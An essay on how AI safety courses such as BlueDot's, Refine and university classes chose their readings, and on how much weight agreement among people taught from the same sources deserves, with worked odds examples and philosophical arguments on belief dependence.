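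The earlier model of shared error shows how little a few readers can do. In that model, 100 people who had used one syllabus were worth 4.8 independent judges. Suppose 10 of them had instead learned from another text, with equally large but unrelated errors. The variance of the group's average would be

0.9² + 0.1² + 4/100 = 0.86

so the group would be worth 5/0.86, or 5.8 independent judges. An even split between the two texts would have made it worth 9.3. Real optional readings probably do less than this, because most people who read them have read the core texts too.

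Jones did not count optional texts that an exercise referred to, because they would have skewed the figures, presumably by having many more readers. If a designer wants participants to read a critic but has no room in the core list, they could therefore set an exercise on the critic's argument.

One of the most popular exercises already gave people different things to read. Each participant researched one topic and explained it to another member of the group, and then everyone discussed it. BlueDot valued the exercise because people enjoyed it and felt obliged to prepare. It could also reduce the gaps in knowledge shared by the whole group, since somebody has read something the others haven't. Sometimes it went badly because people had not done the research.

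BlueDot also used voting exercises, in which participants took a position on an issue. Jones found that they "agreed probably too much", and tried out different statements over the week to get livelier discussions. More controversial statements may bring out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves, but they don't make anyone's beliefs more independent. If ten people agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about whether governments should license it, asking about licences instead of catastrophe will make the group look more divided, although nobody has changed their mind. If BlueDot had kept a few statements fixed and compared the votes from the first and last weeks, it would have had a rough measure of whether opinions converged during the course.

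Jones noticed that discussions seemed more productive when participants had to improve a proposal than when they only had to say why it might fail or argue about whether it was useful. This is plausible, because building something is more fun than finding fault. But people who spend the session improving a technique may never discuss whether it is worth improving.

BlueDot also started writing its own introductions. It wrote an article on scalable oversight because it thought there was no good alternative, and participants especially liked having a quick summary of so many concepts. By the next round it had written much more of its own material, according to Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*.

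Summaries can widen what people know, because someone with an hour might read either one paper or an article that describes ten. But all the article's readers then rely on one writer's account of those papers. If the writer has misunderstood a paper or left out its critics, they will all pick up the same mistake or omission. BlueDot found that most people liked the articles and remembered the techniques, but it did not compare the opinions of people who had read a summary with those of people who had read the originals.

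### New topics and old ones

In June 2024 BlueDot added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness research tries to make AI systems harder to trick into misbehaving, and unlearning research tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. BlueDot added these two topics because researchers were actively working on them and participants had asked about them (BlueDot Impact, 2024). AI control was moved from the governance week, where it had been a little out of place.

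The session gave participants a less speculative subject, where experiments can expose mistakes fairly quickly. But Jones thought the extra week had probably lowered attendance, and considered dropping the control session again because later parts of the course didn't build on it.

Meanwhile, agent foundations, which had been core reading in 2022, was no longer in the course. BlueDot Impact wrote a guide to areas the course left out, with a few paragraphs and some links on each. The guide covered agent foundations, and BlueDot warned participants that most of the course was about current kinds of neural networks, which future systems might not resemble. The guide also covered shard theory, which rejects the idea that a trained system pursues a specified goal. The theory describes the system as having many "shards", each of which influences its decisions in certain situations, much as hunger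 might make a person stop work for lunch.

The rest of the course assumes that AGI will come from something like today's methods and that it will have goals, and both subjects bear on those assumptions. BlueDot was honest in telling participants what they were missing, but judging by the figures for optional readings, probably few followed the links. Adding robustness and dropping agent foundations brought the course closer to mainstream machine learning but made its assumptions about what AGI will be like less varied.

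### The 2025 redesign and the session on objections

BlueDot made a much larger change after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Its staff interviewed more than 50 experts and concluded that the existing courses did not cover enough. According to BlueDot Impact (2025), the experts' proposals ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralised training combined with efforts to make society more resilient. People who worried most about terrorists and other bad actors tended to favour central control, while those who worried most about concentrated power tended to favour decentralisation.

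BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" instead of choosing between them. In this approach, which comes from nuclear safety and aviation, several independent layers of protection each catch some of the failures that get past the others. The layers for AI run from preventing dangerous training to helping society adapt. This goes well beyond the technical supervision at the centre of Ngo's syllabus, and a student who learns it is less likely to assume that one kind of solution must work. But the experts all came from the AI safety community, and BlueDot fixed part of the framing in advance. Participants could argue about how thick each layer should be, but BlueDot said that "the debate shouldn't be whether we need these defensive layers".

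This redesign produced *AGI Strategy*, whose readings in early 2026 came from new people. For the session on steering the race to AGI, BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* listed an essay by Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, an article from the news site Vox arguing that nobody can run a big AI company ethically, and a piece on international stability from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was optional. BlueDot Impact's *Defence in Depth* included both an open letter calling for an AI treaty and Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government-led AGI project. None of these is by Ngo, Christiano or Steinhardt, who wrote half of the opening core readings in 2022.

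The treaty letter and Aschenbrenner's essay disagree strongly about what to do, but they agree that superhuman AI may be near and very dangerous. Students could read both and debate them at length without questioning that shared view.

The early 2026 version also offered four options for studying how AI might cause harm: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over what they used to do), pandemics, and the collapse of critical infrastructure. In the later outline, BlueDot Impact lists loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, without calling them options. If everyone now studies all three, each participant probably learns about more dangers than before, but members of a group share more of their reading.

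That later version has a session called "Examining the objections", followed by one in which participants write their own assessment of the situation. BlueDot's public outline doesn't list the texts for the objections session. The choice of texts matters because Soares's *Four Background Claims* also examined objections, but it covered each in a few sentences alongside his reply. A session that assigned critics' full-length arguments would fill the largest gap in the old syllabus.

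The session comes near the end of the fourth of five units. A session this late misses anyone who has already left, though people do need to understand an argument before they can judge objections to it. In the March 2024 alignment course, 74% of participants attended the last session before the projects, which was BlueDot's best result so far. Some of those who didn't attend may have had the strongest objections. A related course on existential risk has the same order. According to *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*, participants begin with the ideas in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and reach rival frameworks, including the paper "Democratising Risk", in week 7 of 8.

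A wider reading list does not necessarily attract a wider range of people. BlueDot Impact addresses its course page to readers who have already seen some essays and talks and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", so someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy would probably stop reading.

### Recruiting people who think differently

Some designers hoped to get different ideas by bringing in people from other fields. *Key Phenomena in AI Risk* was a seven-week online reading group in summer 2023, supported by PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers on biological and social systems into AI safety. Ammann and particlemania (2023) wrote in *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” (facilitated reading group)* that the group was for people from philosophy, biology, and the cognitive and social sciences, among others. The group also aimed to stay largely neutral about which kind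 of solution would work.

A biologist who knows how natural systems regulate themselves might notice a mistake that a programmer would miss. But the topics were mostly familiar: why a machine could be generally intelligent, why its goals are hard to direct, instrumental convergence, and why supervision might favour deception. In the last week, participants considered a less familiar topic, how a loose collection of systems with no coherent shared goal might still push the world in a harmful direction. This drops the assumption that the danger must come from a single agent with a plan.

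The person who developed the syllabus was a research scholar at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and one of the three people who contributed ideas, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, had worked at MIRI, so the course brought in new people more than new ideas. It was also small, with two to six groups of four to eight people, including the facilitators. For the second round, which began that November, the organisers used participants' feedback to make the readings more focused and added more technical optional ones, according to *Announcing new round of “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” reading group* (2023). They selected applicants partly for their apparent motivation to work on alignment, which would tend to exclude sceptics.

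The most direct attempt to produce researchers who think differently was Refine, a three-month programme run by Conjecture, an AI company in London. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem, and that newcomers got most of their mentoring from people who already had a research direction. So Refine gave its five participants a general mentor who had no research agenda for them to join. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the foundations of alignment, then ten weeks writing up their own ideas and getting feedback.

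Refine aimed to have its participants develop "radically different" research agendas. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022), Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, judges that none of the five did. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. A third was still working on an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more first.

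Shimi mainly blames recruitment. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, which attracted people who were alike in many ways and were never going to attract linguists or sociologists. None of the five was British or American, so having people of different nationalities evidently didn't guarantee a range of ideas. Shimi adds that even PIBBSS, which had assembled a more varied group, found it hard to attract social scientists.

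Other researchers told Shimi that the participants finished with a deep understanding of the alignment problem. The participants may have learned the established picture so well that they found it harder to think of something very different, though five people are far too few to tell. Shimi thought they should have spent more time early on finding holes in existing models of alignment.

BlueDot has looked for people in more places, mostly to grow. For the June 2024 alignment course, it bought adverts on five platforms. An accepted applicant cost about £228 through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter. The adverts on Reddit, Blind (an anonymous forum for employees) and a site for programmers produced no accepted applicants. Recruiting outsiders is possible but much harder than posting on a forum whose readers are already interested.

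*AFFINE* describes a month-long seminar that about thirty people attended in 2026. The organisers worried that funders reward quick, recognisable results, which leads newcomers to adopt an existing way of framing alignment too soon. They also expected AI to become very good at well-specified research, leaving people to find the right questions. Participants used an app to announce which topics they could explain, and learned mostly from each other.

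At first, participants tried to guess what the organisers wanted. The organisers eventually told them that they were there for ambitious theoretical work and that nobody expected results within the month. This relieved the pressure to produce something, but it also ruled out experiments and steered participants toward theory. The mentors included Ngo and Linda Linsefors, who had taken part in Refine. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their picture of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, which could mean that their views had diverged or that they had all shifted in the same direction.

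### Textbooks

A textbook from another tradition can change how a course frames AI risk as well as what students read. The clearest case is Hendrycks's textbook from the Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its outline divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Only the last is close to the main subject of Ngo's syllabus, and the book gives it one chapter, alongside others on safety engineering and collective action. If a company released a system that turned out to be dangerous, a graduate of Ngo's course might first ask what goal the system had learned, while a reader of Hendrycks might ask why nobody had stopped the release.

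Different questions should lead to different mistakes, but nobody appears to have tested whether Hendrycks's readers judge such cases differently. People may also read the book's ideas alongside the older ones. MIT's *Threat Models* lists five core readings for a week on that topic, two of them from the Center for AI Safety. The others include a video on instrumental convergence and an explanation of the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The MIT students added new sources but kept these two older ideas, which come first in the week's stated aims.

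The *AI Safety Atlas* is closer to the original syllabus. Its writers said on Manifund, a website where projects apply for funding, that BlueDot's course had inspired the structure and that most AI safety courses around the world used BlueDot's syllabus as their core. The planned chapters went from AI capabilities and risks through misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals to oversight, interpretability and governance, much as Ngo's weeks had. The plan did keep a chapter on agent foundations.

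The Atlas was meant to make learning easier by offering one coherent text in place of a patchwork of links, in which one paper might use "reward hacking" and another "specification gaming" for much the same thing. *Impact*, from the Atlas's publisher, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says the finished book brings together ideas from more than 650 academic sources. But a handful of writers interpret those sources for students, who read the few core readings of 2022 in the original authors' words.

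Markov Grey, now one of the Atlas's main writers, wrote a one-page summary of every text on the course while taking it in 2022, before the book existed. Many groups shared these summaries, and some of their members read them instead of the assigned texts, relying on one student's notes in place of several dozen readings by many authors.

The Atlas has probably done more than any other text to spread AI safety teaching outside the United States and Britain. CeSIA counts about 100 students a year at the two French universities and 30–50 in each group at the University of British Columbia in Canada, and expected a programme in India to start using it in 2025. But a course in Vancouver that uses a French book modelled on a British syllabus adds less independence than one would expect from its location, because a field gains much less from syllabi that share errors than from separate ones. The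 courses also share a source of money, since Open Philanthropy funded the Atlas.

The book's writers reported, as evidence of its quality, that 90% of participants in ML4Good, a series of training camps, preferred a draft of it to BlueDot's materials. One of the writers had taught at six of the camps. Even if readers do prefer the book, that doesn't make their errors more independent.

### University courses

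Universities are freer to start from other sources, because their lecturers usually have their own field. Scott Niekum's course at the University of Massachusetts, *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026), approaches alignment through machine-learning methods for making systems behave as people want. *Call for suggestions* (Barak, 2025) describes the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan to borrow lessons from software security, aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control for his autumn 2025 course at Harvard.

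Barak also worked part-time on alignment at OpenAI, and disclosed the conflict of interest to students on the course website. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025), he said he was trying to include speakers with different perspectives, but that it was easier to get people from OpenAI and he knew its methods best. The schedule in *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) names ten guests: four from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Eight of the ten therefore worked for companies building the most advanced AI. The topics were more varied than the speakers' employers, and included emotional reliance on AI and military uses of AI, neither of which had a core reading in Ngo's syllabus.

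Of the 65 students, 44 responded to the university's evaluation (Harvard, 2025). One complained that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel", left too little time to question the guests, and discouraged controversy by putting nearly every class on YouTube. However, 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about expressing their views on controversial topics felt comfortable doing so. The complaint about discussion time had wider support. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, reports a fairly strong desire for more time to question speakers and challenge the field's assumptions.

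The evaluation also included a question about whether the course had changed students' views on AI safety, including how likely things were to end well. BlueDot's retrospectives don't mention asking this. About a dozen students wrote answers. One now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem. Another took misalignment more seriously but still saw AI as "a normal technology" in the immediate future. A third said the course had confirmed an existing view and was glad that Barak shared it. The students evidently didn't all leave with the same opinion, but without their answers from September, nobody can tell whether their views had become more similar.

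The coursework may have done the most to reduce correlated error. Every student had to reproduce a result from a published AI safety paper, then change something, such as the model or the data, to see whether the result still held. This is like giving the doctors in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example a second pregnancy test, whereas assigning another reading would only give them another opinion on the first test. If a famous experiment works on just one model, a class that repeats it on five others might discover that. Rinberg came to think that academics could do a lot of good by checking how robust such papers are.

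When the course ran again in autumn 2026, two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, gave the economics lecture, according to Barak (2026). The previous year's main speaker on the subject had been OpenAI's chief economist.

Some university courses assign a full-length argument against the field's usual picture of AI. They most often choose "AI as Normal Technology" by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think utopians and pessimists both wrongly treat AI as something like a separate species. Aalborg University in Denmark requires two parts of the essay in a course on governing AI. Students there consider whether Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules, as it could if AI is normal, or may need new institutions because it is not.

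In January 2026 one university class assigned the essay for the same day as *AI 2027*. The students leading the discussion had to prepare both, while everyone else could choose one. This resembles the even split in the calculation above, and people who had read different texts had to talk to each other. The weakness is that students may choose the text they expect to agree with, which assigning the texts by coin toss would prevent.

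A critical text can be useful in this way even if it is wrong, as long as its mistakes differ from those in the other readings and, ideally, aren't much larger. Superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress were much larger. A lecturer choosing a critic should therefore look for one who makes specific predictions.

### Changing how people read

Redwood Research kept many of the familiar texts in its 2026 *AI Futurism Reading List* for a strategy fellowship, but asked readers to consider whether they agree with them and how well their predictions have held up. Christiano's two routes to catastrophe, for example, are still on the list and are now old enough to compare with events. The selection consists of ideas that the compiler and colleagues regularly use, and the compiler calls it opinionated.

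Some exercises make premises easier to notice. After reading Carlsmith's report on scheming, participants estimate the probability of scheming twice, once from the report's arguments alone and once from everything they know. If someone writes 40% and then 10%, the group can discuss what the report left out. In another exercise, participants enter their own assumptions into an online model of how fast AI will progress and share the resulting forecasts. They can then see whether they disagree about the assumptions or only about what follows from them.

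The reading list is less balanced than the exercises. Its main text against the usual arguments for catastrophe is Turner's critique of several of them, but the list includes only the part on counting arguments, as optional reading. People who worked at Redwood or a few nearby organisations wrote many of the recommended texts. A group could still correct some of its shared errors by checking its predictions carefully, but only on questions where events have begun to provide evidence.

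People who run reading groups have suggested simpler changes, because some participants skim a text and leave believing its conclusion without understanding the argument. They suggest that the group read the text during the meeting, that someone summarise the argument before the discussion, and that participants then try to make a strong case both for and against it. They also suggest that organisers openly invite disagreement and stop trying to persuade people.

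These changes take almost no extra resources and should help people find the weak step in an argument, but they can't supply evidence from sources that nobody in the room has read. They also depend on the facilitator, who may find it hard not to persuade people of something that seems urgent. No trials appear to have tested whether these changes work.

### What did the designers measure?

| Change | Where the new ideas came from | What the designers reported |
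|---|---|---|
| Optional readings at BlueDot | Other texts in the field | Rarely more than 20 readers each |
| Voting exercises at BlueDot | The participants | Too much agreement, so new statements |
| *AGI Strategy* | New authors, mostly on policy | Numbers trained and where alumni work |
| *Key Phenomena in AI Risk* | Participants from other disciplines | Changes made after feedback |
| Refine | Five people's own research | None had a radically different agenda |
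| *AI Safety Atlas* | Over 650 sources, retold by a few writers | Readers, and which text students preferred |
| Barak's Harvard course | Guest speakers and repeated experiments | Ratings, and written answers on changed views |

None of these designers appears to have measured whether participants' beliefs became more or less alike. Refine came closest, because Shimi set out to produce a variety of research agendas, checked for it, and reported that the program had failed to produce it. But people with very different agendas can still share the same beliefs, for example when they agree about the danger and have divided up the work.

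BlueDot judged its 2024 alignment courses by ratings, attendance, understanding and projects. Jones also considered it a common failure when participants did not grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should be motivated to work on. That standard makes sense for a charity that wants more people working on those risks, but it also gives course designers a reason to change the sessions after which participants still disagree with them.

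In principle, the most promising methods are giving different texts to different members of a group, which makes it less likely that everyone starts with the same error, and having students repeat experiments, which can expose an error everyone already has. Adding authors who share the existing authors' premises probably helps much less. For questions that no experiment can settle yet, a course might gain most from recruiting a few people who find its premises implausible but are willing to stay to the end. Refine and PIBBSS found this hardest to do.

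## How much should agreement count among people taught from the same sources?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen could do graduate work at either Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford mainly because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. There he learned to ask whether a truth was analytic or synthetic. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true just because of what its words mean, while the truth of a synthetic one, such as "all bachelors are bad-tempered", depends on what the world is like.

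In his second year at Oxford, Cohen read an article by Harvard's W. V. Quine, who rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Cohen didn't want Quine to be right, but knew that this was no reason to think him wrong. He worked through Quine's arguments, read articles on both sides, and decided that the arguments failed. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first lecture in his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he describes later noticing that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He could not believe this was an accident. If he had gone to Harvard, he would probably have rejected the distinction too, yet where he studied was no evidence for or against it.

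Cohen had done what a conscientious student should do, but he still wasn't independent of his teachers. He thought students at each university found the local arguments more impressive because they heard them from people they knew.

Cohen turned the worry into a general argument. You lack good reason to believe something over its rival unless you can justifiably think your grounds are better than the other side's. Many people hold beliefs from their upbringing or education while knowing that people with a different background have equally good grounds for the opposite, so those beliefs are irrational. Cohen was not sure the argument was sound, but found it hard to fault. The argument doesn't threaten someone who learned as a child that the earth is round, because that person can point to overwhelming evidence that flat-earthers lack.

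Alignment falls between these cases. Someone who has taken an alignment course knows the argument for instrumental convergence, while most of the AI experts in Field's survey had at best heard of the term. Knowing that argument gives the graduate an advantage over those experts that Cohen did not have over his Harvard contemporaries. But Cohen also warns against trusting your own side because its case looks deeper to you, since the other side's case may look just as deep to them. A machine-learning researcher who thinks the danger is small may have good reasons that Ngo's core readings never covered.

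### What should someone who learned from one syllabus believe?

In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) doubts that the origin of a belief is a separate problem. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people who know the arguments disagree with him. A graduate of an alignment course should therefore worry less about what a different course would have taught than about whether well-informed people reject the conclusions of the one they took.

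But a lack of disagreement isn't always reassuring. Vavova (2016) points out in *Irrelevant Influences* that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would dissent, yet everyone would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Similarly, if every alignment researcher had learned from the same syllabus, their unanimity could not show that the syllabus was right.

Vavova imagines an experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that the video showed half the participants hidden images that made them misread the data. You can't reason that since pets do help, and you believe they do, you must be in the half that didn't see the images, because that assumes the belief in question. You need to judge your chance of error without relying on the belief or the arguments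 that led you to it, and here that chance is high enough that you should be less confident.

Vavova's rule is to revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. It does not require you to prove your own reliability first, which nobody could do for all their beliefs at once. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good, and at least one group of students had to be wrong, so he should have become less confident. He could have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that Harvard's Quine was very charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely than Oxford's to be swayed by their teacher.

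By this rule, evidence of an error is a reason to doubt the claims it affects, but having used only one syllabus is not enough reason to doubt everything in it. For example, a 2022 participant has good reason to distrust the course's timeline for AGI, because its figure for algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low. That error is much weaker evidence about whether a trained system can learn the wrong goal.

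Permissivists think that people can sometimes look at the same evidence and reasonably reach different conclusions, as palaeontologists seem to do about what killed the dinosaurs. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that in such cases you needn't give up a belief when you learn that you got it from your community. Another community would have given you a different belief, but both would have been reasonable.

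One objection is that a belief should also look likely to be true when you set aside your own reasoning. Schoenfield replies by imagining a perfectly rational caveman who considers alone whether God exists. If the evidence permits either answer, he too has no independent reason to think his answer is true. The objection would forbid him any opinion on the question even though nobody has influenced him, so it can't explain what is wrong with being influenced.

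If the evidence about whether future AI will have goals permits either answer, a hundred course graduates can all be reasonable in answering yes. A graduate can take some comfort from that, but an outsider who knows only that they are reasonable has learned very little about whether they are right.

Even the graduate can take only limited reassurance, because Schoenfield is less sure about beliefs that people form late, as Cohen did. A belief from childhood has usually shaped the rest of a person's thinking, while one from graduate school may conflict with standards the person already had. The same concern applies to alignment courses, which mostly teach adults.

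*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) makes this conflict the central test. Pilots who are short of oxygen can reason badly while feeling clear-headed, so a pilot who notices that the plane is very high should distrust a fuel calculation, even if it is correct. Cohen should likewise lose confidence if Oxford made its students accept arguments that fell short of their own standards. Elga thinks Cohen could keep his belief if Oxford had instead changed those standards and he was applying them properly.

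An engineer who never trusts untested software might accept an untested argument about superintelligence because everyone in the discussion group admires its author. By Elga's test, the engineer should then be less confident. But if a course has persuaded the engineer that some dangers must be judged before anyone can test for them, Elga sees no special reason for doubt. Vavova would still ask whether there is independent evidence that people taught this way tend to be wrong. That seems the safer question, because a course could teach bad standards effectively.

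Many graduates will have some reason to worry about what they learned, but not enough to abandon it. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that the worry gives people reason to address it. An alignment researcher could do so by reading a serious critic or testing the premise that matters most to their work.

### An outsider counts ten endorsements

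Someone outside the field usually can't judge the arguments and has to rely on which researchers believe what. Suppose ten researchers endorse the claim that training AI systems to please human raters makes the systems hide their mistakes. Seven cite the same introductory text, and three cite separate experiments.

Suppose the outsider starts with even odds that the claim is true. The text and each experiment have a 75% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false. Each independent source of support therefore multiplies the odds by three.

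If the outsider treats all ten researchers as independent sources, the odds become 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. But if the seven would have endorsed whatever the text claimed, there are only four sources, and the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1. The three experiments alone would give 27 to 1, and the seven readers and their text only 3 to 1.

Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* (2019) that if you could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than one person's belief. Anyone who knew that the seven trusted the text could have predicted what they would say, but nobody could have been sure in advance that the three experiments would agree.

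The seven endorsements are stronger evidence if the readers checked the argument. This example assumes that the argument is sound if the claim is true and has a fault if the claim is false. It also assumes that a careful reader has a 30% chance of finding the fault and a 10% chance of mistakenly rejecting a sound argument. A careful reader will then endorse the text 90% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false. Seven such endorsements multiply the odds that the claim is true by (0.9/0.7)⁷, or about 5.8, while two more experiments would multiply them by more.

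This also assumes that readers miss the fault independently. If the fault is in a premise about future AI systems that none of them can check, they will all miss it for the same reason, and agreement among the seven will again add no evidence beyond the text itself.

A researcher who reads the text and then tests its claim adds much more evidence than one who only reads it. One new experiment that supports the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by three, about as much as four or five careful readings. The researcher may also know which step of the argument is weakest and so design a better test. Reading the text could bias the researcher, but even if wishful thinking doubled the chance of seeing support for a false claim, from 25% to 50%, the result would still multiply the odds by 1.5, compared with about 1.3 for one careful reading.

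| What the outsider knows | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Ten researchers agree, counted as independent | 59,049 to 1 |
| Seven trusted one text, and three ran experiments | 81 to 1 |
| The same, but one of the seven also ran an experiment | 243 to 1 |
| All seven checked the text, and three ran experiments | 470 to 1 |
| The same, but three other careful readers rejected the text | 17 to 1 |

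The last row shows why it matters who is missing from the count. Seven out of ten people endorsed the argument, which is the share of careful readers who would endorse it if the claim were false. But an outsider who heard only from people who had stayed in the field might never learn about the three who didn't endorse it.

The outsider should also check where the text got its evidence. If it only summarises one of the three experiments, there are three sources rather than four, and the 81 to 1 in the second row falls to 27 to 1. This happened with Cotra's forecast and the optional reading that seemed to confirm it.

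### When discounting goes too far

Discounting the seven readers doesn't make their text any less reliable. Suppose it reports a result so well tested that it would be 99 times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. The seven readers and their text would then be stronger evidence than the three experiments together, even if none of the seven had checked anything. Shared schooling is a good way to pass on truths such as the roundness of the earth, which almost everyone who knows it learned from someone else.

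The same discount applies to critics. An outsider should treat seven sceptics who all cite "AI as Normal Technology" much like seven researchers who all cite Bostrom. Sceptics who cite nothing may also share an education, perhaps in machine-learning departments that hardly discussed catastrophic risk. Someone who discounts only the side that sounds alarmist, or only the side that sounds complacent, will end up further from the truth than someone who counts every person on both sides equally.

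Believing something because of a course also doesn't make it false, though it's easy to confuse the two. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay with the same title as Cohen's lecture, argues that Cohen's argument is fallacious and confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Cohen himself still thought Quine was wrong. If a student read Bostrom only because a friend left the book on a train, the argument for instrumental convergence would be no weaker.

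A worthless endorsement should not change an outsider's opinion. In the example, if the seven readers' text also turned out to be worthless, the outsider would still have odds of 27 to 1 from the experiments. Without the experiments, the odds would return to even.

### Questions to ask about a consensus

Someone who hears that most experts agree about AI, in either direction, could ask:

- What exactly do they agree on? Researchers who all think AI is dangerous may disagree about how a disaster would happen, so the evidence for any one route may be much weaker than the headline suggests.
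- Who chose the people in the survey, and who didn't reply?
- What does each person give as a reason, and where did that source get its evidence?
- Could you have predicted their answers from their reading list, even if the claim were false?
- How many people read the same material and rejected it, or left without forming a view?
- Has anyone tested the claim in a way that could have gone against it, and has a separate group repeated the test?
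- What do people who learned the subject elsewhere think, and how good is their record?
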